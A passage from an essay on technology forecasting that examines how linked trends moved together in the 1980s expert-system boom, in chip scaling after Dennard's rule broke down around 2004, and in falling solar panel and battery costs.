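Another part of the program, the inference engine, chains the rules together. Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive. One rule might be that a disk drive needs a controller, another that a controller needs a slot in the cabinet, and another that a full cabinet calls for a second cabinet. In forward chaining, the engine applies every rule whose "if" part is true of the order, adds the conclusions to its stock of facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a diagnosis, and looks for rules and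 facts that would support it.

In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford University built DENDRAL, which many regard as the first expert system, to identify molecules from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum concluded that the success of such a program depends on the amount and quality of its knowledge (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). If he was right, engineers could improve systems by adding rules, and the number of rules was a natural indicator of progress.

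The best-known commercial example was XCON, which checked orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital offered so many components that some orders included incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones. Technical editors had been correcting the orders by hand, and several attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version of XCON in 1980, with about 750 rules. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, reported in *R1 And Beyond* that a few years later XCON was configuring every VAX-11 computer Digital made in the United States.

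By the mid-1980s, Digital estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million and reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

XCON was also expensive to maintain. It had about 1,000 rules when Digital's own staff took it over, 2,500 by about 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. About half the rules changed every year, so by 1987 the staff were changing some 3,100 rules a year, more than the whole system had contained three years earlier. Digital's engineers had needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain it. The company then set up training with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of any expert system. By 1987 Digital was rewriting XCON in a new language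 to make it easier to change. A growing rule count meant that a system contained more knowledge, but also that it took more work to keep correct.

### How the indicators fed one another

The number of expert systems in use rose from very few in 1980 to several hundred by the middle of the decade. The National Bureau of Standards (1982), a US government agency, reported that the technology had been confined to academic laboratories in the 1970s but was becoming cost-effective. In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that an expert system called PROSPECTOR had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Stories like this attracted customers and investors, and the new companies competed for the few people who could build the systems, offering students $30,000 a year to leave graduate school. Attendance at the main American AI conference also grew, but this was hardly separate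 evidence, since companies that were hiring had good reason to send people.

Sales of specialised computers depended on the same spending. Many AI programmers worked in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary machines, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed a computer for it. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report that most of the 21 founders of Symbolics, the largest maker of these Lisp machines, came from MIT's AI laboratory. A 1985 sales quotation that jjwiseman (2005) posted in *Christmas Special* lists one Symbolics model at $129,900, after a discount of $55,500. The buyers were mostly people building AI software, so Lisp machine sales largely reflected how much money those people had.

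The public programmes were linked even more directly. In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers with human-like intelligence. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already wanted a large increase in funding, and in 1982 he justified it by pointing to Japan. Congress approved the resulting Strategic Computing programme in December 1983, and the programme spent an extra $1 billion over ten years. Britain started its own response to Japan, the Alvey programme, the same year.

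Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe their own argument about the Japanese threat. According to Roland and Shiman, they had visited Japan and come back convinced that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that he had still used the threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. A forecaster who counted three governments as three independent judgements that AI was about to succeed would have been double-counting, because Japan's planners had drawn on American research and their plan partly reflected American optimism.

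Market forecasts drew on much the same sources. For example, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a trade newsletter that described its method as "less than scientific", asked vendors about their sales, customers, number of employees and product uses, then projected the year ahead. A vendor that had just raised money could report growth on several of these measures at once. An optimistic forecast also made it easier for vendors to raise more money and for managers to get AI projects approved, and the next survey would then count both kinds of spending as market growth.

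The shared cause was a belief that the early successes would carry over to much larger and more general systems, and the money this belief attracted. Investment may be driving several AI indicators today in a similar way. Feigenbaum's career shows how closely research, business and policy were connected. He led the work on DENDRAL and helped develop MYCIN, a system for medical diagnosis. He then helped found Teknowledge, one of the leading start-ups, and owned shares in another, IntelliCorp, where he sat on the board. He also co-wrote the book that did most to alarm Congress about Japan.

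### What people predicted

*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, argued that Japan was about to dominate AI, as it had other technologies invented in the United States, and that Americans did not see the danger. Feigenbaum told a congressional committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable, and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond. The Japanese timetable implied that such machines would exist by the early 1990s.

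Under Strategic Computing, DARPA promised expert systems with 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so DARPA needed 15 times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed. Faster computers might provide the speed, but people still had to supply the rules. MYCIN's builders had spent twenty person-years on 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped to avoid this with a "generic" system with built-in reasoning methods, which would need only the knowledge for a particular job.

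Market analysts predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, a figure that Gill (1995) recalls in *Early Expert-Systems*.

A few well-placed people were sceptical at the time. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the military uses DARPA had chosen, but two members of its panel dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on the country's first computerised air defence system, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led development of the software for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what engineers could do. Their objections appeared deep inside a generally favourable report, a year after Congress had approved the money.

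### The fall after 1987

The market for Lisp machines began to collapse in 1987, as general-purpose workstations became powerful enough to run the same software. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year, and lost money again the next year. The four start-ups that had led the American expert-system software business all lost money in 1987–88 and cut staff.

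Losses also spread from one company to another. Texas Instruments, the second-largest seller of Lisp machines, lost money on its AI and industrial automation activities in 1987. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 Net Sales Declined Moderately* lists several reasons, including money set aside after the bankruptcy of a major customer for which Texas Instruments manufactured equipment. The customer was presumably Lisp Machine Inc., which also made Lisp machines. An investor holding shares in several of these companies would have been much less protected than the number of companies suggested.

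DARPA had the same problem with its generic expert system. It chose Teknowledge from about fifty proposals and then added IntelliCorp, which Roland and Shiman describe as hedging its bet. But both companies had grown out of Feigenbaum's research at Stanford and had offices within a few miles of each other. Teknowledge's program was late and did not sell. IntelliCorp's researchers improved separate parts of theirs, but nobody made the parts work together after the project leader left in 1987. Both companies survived by going back to custom systems for individual clients.

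By then DARPA had a new head of computing, Jacob Schwartz, who thought AI was possible in principle but still lacked the basic ideas it needed. He compared the attempt to rowing to the moon, where adding more rowers does not help. DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and Schwartz told both companies not to expect further support for their tools. Japan's project ended in 1992, having produced experimental parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, but no machine with human-like intelligence.

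The market reached about a tenth of the forecast $4 billion. Falling prices may explain some of the error, because a company could use an expert system without buying a Lisp machine. Teknowledge charged $12,000 for a program that ran on IBM personal computers, less than a tenth of the price on the Symbolics quotation. In Britain, a survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins for the Alvey programme's managers found that businesses made little use of American workstations and mostly ran cheap software on personal computers. An analyst could have predicted the number of users correctly and still overestimated revenue several times over by assuming that each would buy a specialised machine.

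Gill's survey is the best evidence on what happened to the systems themselves. He took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were still thriving. The catalogue covered systems prominent enough for its compilers to know about, so the results may not apply to small programs that companies built for themselves.

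### Technical limits and quiet successes

Instead of sharing a cause, the indicators may have fallen together because the technology had reached its limits. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their rules did not cover, and acquiring knowledge for them was slow. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation had been narrow, brittle and isolated. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote that programming directly in Lisp, as in early systems like DENDRAL, was appropriate when the necessary knowledge was small and seldom had to change. Large companies tended to have problems that required more knowledge and more frequent changes, as XCON's thousands of changing rules show.

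DARPA's planners believed that slow hardware had held AI back, and they called for a computer that could perform a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. By 1988 a machine they had funded, the second model of the Connection Machine, was sustaining between two and ten billion on large problems, but the generic expert system still failed. This suggests that speed was not the main obstacle, although the evidence is imperfect because these figures measure arithmetic and expert systems mostly manipulate symbols. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that the programme may have run into bottlenecks that no amount of effort could have removed at the time.

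Strategic Computing's other AI projects make a purely financial explanation harder to accept. Speech recognition and the processing of written English met or exceeded their targets, while computer vision fell furthest short. If money alone had determined the results, these projects should have done about equally well, but their success also depended on the problem each was trying to solve.

Technical limits do not fully explain Gill's results either. He found that most abandoned systems had not failed to meet their technical or economic objectives. More important reasons were that users did not accept them, developers left, company priorities changed, or nobody managed the transition from development to maintenance. Some of these problems were partly technical, since losing developers does more harm when a program needs constant revision by specialists. Even so, the survey is strong evidence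 against the idea that the systems simply did not work.

Some defenders of expert systems argue that the technology succeeded quietly, inside ordinary software. People in the field often stopped calling a program AI once it was useful, a habit that gave Phillips (1999) the title of a thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, worked on a system for running the below-decks operations of an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked how much AI was in it, he said there was none. Companies could also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Software Memories' *AI memories* recalls a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights was gaining the airline more than $100 million a year. The airline did not allow public discussion of the subject again for a long time. If the figure was right, most of the indicators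 missed one of the most profitable systems of the decade.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, and 97 per cent of the papers had appeared since 1986. Reports of working systems were multiplying while the companies that sold the tools were in trouble. This was partly because companies usually write about a system only after it has been running for a while. They also rarely write about failures. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles. Some expert systems did succeed, but they fell far short of the market that analysts had predicted and the reasoning machines that governments were paying for.

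The shared-cause account fits the timing best. Start-ups, Lisp machine sales and public funding all depended on confidence that much more capable systems were coming, and all three fell within a few years of one another. Systems that already paid for themselves could survive the loss of that confidence, as about a third of Gill's did. The technical limits explain why the more capable systems did not arrive, and so why confidence was bound to run out eventually, but not why so many indicators had looked healthy until then. The indicators looked healthy because people were still spending money in the expectation that the limits would be overcome.

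### The warnings

None of the indicators usually cited was independent. The number of systems in use came closest, because companies would eventually drop systems that did not help them. But the count included new projects that companies had started because of the publicity, and it took years to learn which would last.

The work needed to maintain the rules was a better warning. It depended on how often the facts of a business changed and how hard the rules were to revise, and neither improved when investors became more enthusiastic. At a symposium in 1983, well before the market fell, Polit described this problem in the field's most celebrated success. A forecaster could have asked other companies how many hours they spent maintaining each hundred rules, and whether that figure was falling. If it was not, adding rules would eventually take more skilled people than the industry could train.

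The other warning was the rapid improvement of ordinary computers, driven by a much larger market that had little to do with AI. In his 1984 dissent, Brooks recommended that the Pentagon build on small, powerful machines of this kind, since commercial competition was already driving their development. Anyone comparing their prices with those of Lisp machines could have seen that Lisp machines were in danger, whatever happened to expert systems. The improvement in ordinary computers had a separate cause from the other trends, contradicted them, and proved the more reliable guide.

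## Computer chips: density, speed and power after 1974

The ordinary computers that displaced Lisp machines in the late 1980s used chips that were improving in several ways at once. Each generation held more transistors, ran faster, used less energy per operation and did the same work for less money. People came to call all these trends Moore's law. For about thirty years it hardly mattered which trend they meant, because one physical rule tied them together. Around 2004, part of that rule stopped holding. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds, which the industry had expected to pass 10 gigahertz (10 billion cycles a second) by 2010, stayed near 4 gigahertz.

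### What Moore predicted

Putting more components on a chip spreads its fixed costs more thinly but makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five such numbers from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The number was doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the lowest-cost number at 50 and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

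That forecast held up, and Moore later lengthened the doubling time to two years. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's head of architecture, calculated that the number of transistors in Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the company's first processor.

Moore forecast component counts and costs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks lists other doublings that people later called Moore's law, including transistor switching speed. Cost per transistor is the closest to Moore's own claim. If a square centimetre of chip always costs the same to make and holds twice as many transistors every two years, the cost per transistor falls 29 per cent a year. That matches the historical average in the 2007 *Executive Summary* of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared plan.

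Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, and raising it requires faster transistors as well as more of them. Program speed follows even less directly from transistor counts, because a processor often has to wait for data. Gelsinger wrote that clock speeds rose fiftyfold over the 1990s while main memory's response time barely fell. The wait for one memory read grew from the time needed to run a few instructions to the time needed to run hundreds.

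### Dennard's scaling rule

Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without giving off more heat per unit area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM worked out the details in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns a current on or off. Dennard's team considered dividing all of its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulation under the gate, and its voltages by the same factor k. Since voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside stays the same, and the small transistor works like the large one.

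Its area falls by k², so k² times as many transistors fit on the chip. The current falls by k. So does the capacitance, which is the charge needed per volt, because it is proportional to area divided by insulation thickness. The other results follow:

switching time = capacitance × voltage / current, which changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k

power per transistor = voltage × current, which changes by (1/k)(1/k) = 1/k²

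heat per area = power per transistor × density, which changes by (1/k²)(k²) = 1

The chip can therefore run k times as fast with k² times as many transistors, and it gets no hotter. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at k = 5, and their electrical behaviour closely matched the prediction.

Manufacturers usually shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, which doubled the density. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. If the voltage stays fixed while capacitance falls by 1.4 and clock speed rises by 1.4, each transistor uses as much power as before. Because the same area now holds twice as many transistors, it produces twice as much heat.

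| Change per generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

After three generations at fixed voltage, a chip of the same size would use 800 watts instead of 100. Even if designers stopped raising the clock speed, heat would grow by 40 per cent a generation unless they found other ways to reduce power.

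Dennard's rule describes an unusually clear case of one cause, shrinking transistors, driving several trends. In a talk on the drivers of Moore's law, Keast (2006) listed lower cost per function, faster transistors and lower energy use as consequences of smaller features. A forecaster in 1995 with separate charts of density, clock speed, energy per operation and cost was therefore looking at four effects of the same process. Density depended only on smaller transistors, but raising speed without producing more heat also required lower voltage. Anyone who knew the derivation of Dennard's rule could have worked out which trends would break if voltage didn't fall.

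### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that one property did not scale as transistors shrank. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it turns on. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 volts taken off the threshold, according to Sebastian Nickel's review of the episode in a comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay about forecasting methods.

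The commercial transistors that Dennard's team started from had a threshold of about 2 volts, so designers could lower it for decades before leakage had much effect on a chip's total power. The effect then grew very quickly, because dividing a threshold of 0.4 volts by 1.4 lowers it by 0.11 volts and multiplies leakage by about 14. Forecasters would have found little sign of this in data from the 1980s, although the physics was already in textbooks.

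Designers could instead have lowered only the supply voltage, but this would have slowed the chip, because the current through a switched-on transistor depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. Meanwhile, the insulation under the gate had become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it. Intel began selling chips with a better insulating material in 2007, but this didn't bring back the old rate of voltage reduction.

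Slow wires were an obstacle as well as heat. According to ITRS, a transistor in one-micron technology took about 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch, and a signal took about 1 picosecond to travel along a millimetre of wire. For a future 35-nanometre technology, ITRS projected 1 picosecond for the transistor and 250 for the wire. Even if heat had not been a problem, a chip would have had trouble using such fast transistors across its whole width.

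Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and using the extra transistors for more processors and more memory on each chip. Gelsinger estimated that memory uses about a tenth as much power as logic. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for so many decades without Dennard's rule, because the chips would have melted. This is convincing up to about 2004 but too strong for the years since, when transistor counts kept growing because designers gave up faster clocks.

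### Forecasts of 10 gigahertz and more

Intel's forecasters had once been too cautious about speed. In 1989 they extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4, which Intel launched in 2000, had 42 million transistors, close to the forecast, but ran at 1.5 gigahertz, six times the 250 megahertz figure.

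The next forecasts went wrong in the opposite direction. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, published while the Pentium 4 was new, reports that Intel expected its processors to have at least 400 million transistors, run at 10 gigahertz and need less than 1 volt by 2005. In early 2002 Intel engineers got part of a processor to run at 10 gigahertz in the laboratory. The *New York Times* reported this under the headline *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002). According to Design & Reuse's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors*, the company was expected to sell processors of 10 to 20 gigahertz by the end of the decade. Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 gigahertz and a billion transistors for 2010.

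A slide in the Intel lecture *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives a speed of 3.8 gigahertz for 2005 and 1.7 billion transistors for that year's largest chip. Intel's John Crawford had expected the first billion-transistor processor in 2007, according to eWeek's *Intel Looks to 1 Billion-Transistor Chip*. So at about the same time, and from the same history of shrinking, people at Intel made a transistor forecast that was two years too late and a speed forecast at least five times too high.

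The industry roadmap contained the same mistake. It had more than 800 contributors, and suppliers used it to plan their equipment years ahead. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the clock-speed table from the 2001 edition. The table below compares its speeds, in gigahertz, with the 2007 edition's and with those of Intel's fastest desktop processors.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's fastest desktop processors |
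|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | under 4 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | about 4 |

Even counting IBM's mainframe processors, which ran at a little over 5 gigahertz, the forecasts in the later rows were too high. The 2005 edition of the roadmap still projected that clock speeds would grow by 17 per cent a year until 2022. Two years later the roadmap's design group cut this to 8 per cent, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip, and by 2011 the projected rate was down to about 4 per cent.

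The voltage forecasts failed along with the speed forecasts. The 2001 edition projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.7 volts in 2007, but the 2007 edition gave 1.1 volts. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, each operation would use about 2.5 times as much energy as planned. Anyone who treated speed and voltage as independent risks would have badly underestimated the chance of missing both. The 2001 edition could project such low voltages only by also projecting that leakage would rise a hundredfold between 2001 and 2007.

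The roadmap's editors described its figures as targets, which can be useful even if the industry misses them, but readers used the tables as forecasts.

### Who gave warning

The clearest warnings came from people who knew what had produced the speed gains. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, and Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, attributed a factor of 1.4 to faster transistors and another 1.4 to pipelining, in which designers divide the work into shorter steps so that fewer transistors switch in succession during each one. Designers could not keep shortening the steps, because each needs some minimum amount of switching to do anything useful. Kahng concluded that clock speeds could no longer double every generation. His group's table showed slower growth but still reached 28.8 gigahertz, because the group had accounted for the limit on pipelining but not yet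 for the limit on heat.

Gelsinger warned a conference in February 2001 that if existing trends continued, chips would consume far too much power for any practical use. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported that he compared the heat of future chips to that of nuclear reactors by the end of the decade and the surface of the sun by 2015. He recommended putting several processors on one chip and letting each work on a second task while it waited for memory. Both remedies get more work from a chip without a faster clock, so it is odd that he ended the same paper by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz.

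Nickel found that specialists had also got the timing about right. In a 1995 paper, Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi described the leakage problems and concluded that they would stay manageable until about 2004. The roadmap listed leakage among the obstacles with no known solution. Yet Nickel found nobody who had firmly predicted that speeds would level off, only people who said they might.

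Experts had good reason to hesitate. Clock speeds had stalled once before, in the mid-1980s, and picked up again after manufacturers changed to a different kind of circuit. The 1999 roadmap had forecast 2.1 gigahertz for 2001, and manufacturers were on course to reach it, according to Design & Reuse (2001). Transistors were also shrinking ahead of schedule. The 1999 edition had placed 100-nanometre technology in 2005, and the 2001 edition brought this forward to 2003, according to Semiconductor Digest. Forecasters who learned from these errors would have raised their estimates for everything. Higher estimates were sensible for density, but faster shrinking brought the heat problem closer.

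### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for combining such trends. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presents dozens of exponential curves to support a general law that technological progress accelerates. Many of the curves describe chips, including transistors per processor, the price of a transistor, the price of memory, and clock speed. These trends all depended on shrinking transistors, so each added little evidence to the others.

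Other curves had different immediate causes. Magnetic disks improved through advances in materials and recording heads, and DNA sequencing became cheaper largely through better chemistry and automation, though it also needed cheap computers. Kurzweil's strongest evidence was a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 since about 1900, which runs from mechanical calculators through relays and vacuum tubes to chips. If the trend had continued through so many changes of technology, the end of one scaling rule might not stop it. This is a fair argument about the cost of computing, but it doesn't support the separate chart of clock speed.

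That chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, also relied on forecasts for more than a third of the period it covered. According to its source note, the points from 1976 to 1999 come from a study of personal computers, and those from 2001 to 2016 come from the 2002 update of the industry roadmap. Real speeds had already fallen behind the forecast by the time the book came out. In 1978, Lewis Perl had similarly added the utilities' own estimates to his data on reactor costs.

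Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 more favourably than volunteers did. In 2010 he judged 86 per cent of 147 predictions correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions, and they judged fewer than half of those for 2009 true and more than half of those for 2019 false. Many of the predictions concerned how people would use computers, which depends on much more than hardware.

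Even a prediction about hardware alone can be hard to grade. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. The main processor in such a computer fell well short, but by the end of 2009 a graphics card costing less than $400 could do more than two trillion. The prediction was right for programs that suited the graphics card but wrong for most others.

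### Parallel chips and the slower trend since

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, contain thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time at modest clock speeds. They are the main evidence that progress in computing did not end around 2004. Gelsinger uses a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack to explain why the approach works. Doubling the area of a processor makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, while two processors of the original size can do nearly twice as much work if the work can be divided between them.

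Many programs are hard to split across processors. If a tenth of a program's running time consists of steps that must run in sequence, sixteen processors make it only 6.4 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than ten times as fast. Training an AI model is unusually easy to split, and companies have bought far more chips to do it, so the compute used for training has grown much faster than chips have improved.

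The most recent figures suggest that the underlying trends have slowed. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a 2025 review of a forecast from late 2021, finds that the densest chips on sale had only about 35 per cent more transistors per area than Apple's M1, which came out in 2020. Doubling every two years would have given more than five times as many. The newest manufacturing processes were expected to increase the density of on-chip memory by just under 20 per cent, and the density of ordinary computer memory was doubling about once a decade. The speed gains of AI chips nevertheless far exceeded any effect of density, partly because designers had devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses.

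The review gives a rough estimate by the AI model Claude that operations per joule, for numbers of the same length, rose by a factor of 2.9 over the period, or about 30 per cent a year. Under Dennard's rule, the energy for one switching operation falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7, per generation, so two generations in four years would have improved efficiency by a factor of about 7.5. AI chips also increasingly use shorter, less precise numbers, which raises the count of operations further, but each operation does less.

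Gaming cards show how much improvements in performance per dollar and per watt still depend on smaller transistors. According to Nvidia's specifications, its top card of 2022, the RTX 4090, performed 83 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, cost $1,599 at launch and drew 450 watts. Its successor in 2025, the RTX 5090, performed 105 trillion, cost $1,999 and drew 575 watts. Both were made with the same generation of manufacturing technology, and their operations per dollar and per watt differed by less than 2 per cent. The newer card was much faster at AI work, mainly because it could calculate using numbers with fewer bits.

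With parallel computing, forecasts of cheaper computation therefore still hold for work that divides well, though at a slower rate than before. Parallel computing does not support the forecasts for clock speed or for programs whose steps must run in order. It also does not show that the agreement among the older trends was good evidence, because much of the later progress came from specialised designs that the older charts did not measure. Specialisation may stop yielding gains, as pipelining did, because designers can devote only so much of a chip to one kind of arithmetic.

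## Solar panels and batteries: linked trends that continued

Forecasters would have done badly with solar power if they had learned from reactors, expert systems and clock speeds to distrust trends that move together. Solar panels and the batteries that store their power for use after dark were getting cheaper, while installations and factories were growing. These trends were closely linked and could have stalled together, but they continued for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) report that the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

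### Forecasts that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plots its solar projections against actual installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern in Hoekstra's chart. The agency's main scenario projected that yearly installations would stay at about their current level. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure but again projected almost no growth from there.

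One projection had the world adding 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling off in 2017, according to Business Insider. In 2018, the International Energy Agency forecast that additions would decline to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That also exceeded the agency's more recent forecast of 540 gigawatts a year through 2035, reported in TaiyangNews' *IEA*.

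The agency's shorter-term forecasts had the same problem. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* found that the agency's 2021 forecast for that year's growth in wind and solar was nearly 40 per cent higher than its forecast from a year earlier, when it expected the pandemic to do more damage. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* found that the agency's forecast for renewable capacity had grown by 76 per cent in the two years to late 2022.

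In the agency's defence, its scenarios show where particular policies would lead, and governments kept adding new ones. A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarises, also found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, although those of solar were far too low.

Hoekstra counted misses in every year since 2002. Because the editions all assumed that solar growth would level off, the misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to many separate ones, and they are weaker evidence that the next forecast will also be too low than their number suggests. The assumption would be correct in the year that growth did level off.

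Growth in yearly solar additions may now have stopped. Additions grew by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025, according to figures from SolarPower Europe, an industry association, reported by PV Tech. The association expects an 8 per cent fall in 2026, the first in more than 20 years, according to PVTIME's *612GW! SolarPower Europe forecasts new global PV additions for 2026*. The IEA's latest forecast is 3,600 gigawatts for 2026–2031, an average of 600 a year (Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The agency is therefore again predicting a flat line, but this time the industry association also expects a pause.

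### The experience curve and the calendar

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. This rule is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. If x is cumulative production, cost is proportional to x^(−b), so each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The obvious alternative is a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is built.

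The two rules seem to make very different claims, but Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that they are often impossible to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), substituting this for x gives:

cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−b) = e^(−bgt)

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for 30 years, while costs fell by roughly 10 per cent a year. At that rate production doubles every 1.9 years, and in 1.9 years cost falls by 18 per cent. The record therefore fits a cost decline of 18 per cent per doubling of production as well as it fits a decline of 10 per cent per year.

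The two rules give different forecasts once growth slows. The world had about 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity at the start of 2026. Adding 600 gigawatts a year for ten years would triple the total, which is 1.6 doublings. The experience curve then predicts that costs will fall by 27 per cent over the decade, while the time trend predicts 65 per cent. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress doesn't slow when a technology matures, which would favour the time trend, but they prefer the experience curve because it makes progress depend on effort.

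### How cost and deployment drive each other

Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra sales let manufacturers build bigger factories and gain experience, which makes panels cheaper again. A simple model gives an idea of how strong this loop can be. Let a be the rate at which sales would grow if prices never changed, because of subsidies, climate policy or rising incomes. Let ε be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If output grows at rate g and prices follow costs, the experience curve lowers the price at rate bg, which adds εbg to the growth of sales:

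g = a + εbg, so g = a / (1 − εb)

This holds as long as εb is less than 1. With b = 0.3 and ε = 1.7, the loop roughly doubles growth. If the outside push is 20 per cent a year, output grows by about 40 per cent a year and cost falls by about 12 per cent. If the push weakens to 5 per cent, output growth settles at about 10 per cent a year and the fall in cost at about 3 per cent.

Both trends are proportional to the outside push, so they continue together while it lasts and slow together when it weakens. The loop makes it less likely that one will stop while the other continues, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether both will continue. The loop also helped solar power keep going, because the experience gained through a subsidy remains after the subsidy ends. When one government cut its support, buyers elsewhere could still get the cheaper panels.

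Cheap batteries make extra solar panels more useful, and plentiful midday solar power makes storage more profitable. But manufacturers also gained experience by making batteries for electronics and cars, so battery costs fell partly for reasons unrelated to solar power. The world added roughly 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, more than the annual record for new gas-fired capacity, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

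The loop also helps explain why so many forecasts were too cautious. Large models of the energy system calculate deployment from costs and costs from deployment, so a small error can grow quickly. To stop solar from taking over implausibly fast, modellers limited how quickly it could spread and set "floor costs" below which its price could not fall. Way and colleagues show that actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and they know of no empirical evidence for the floors.

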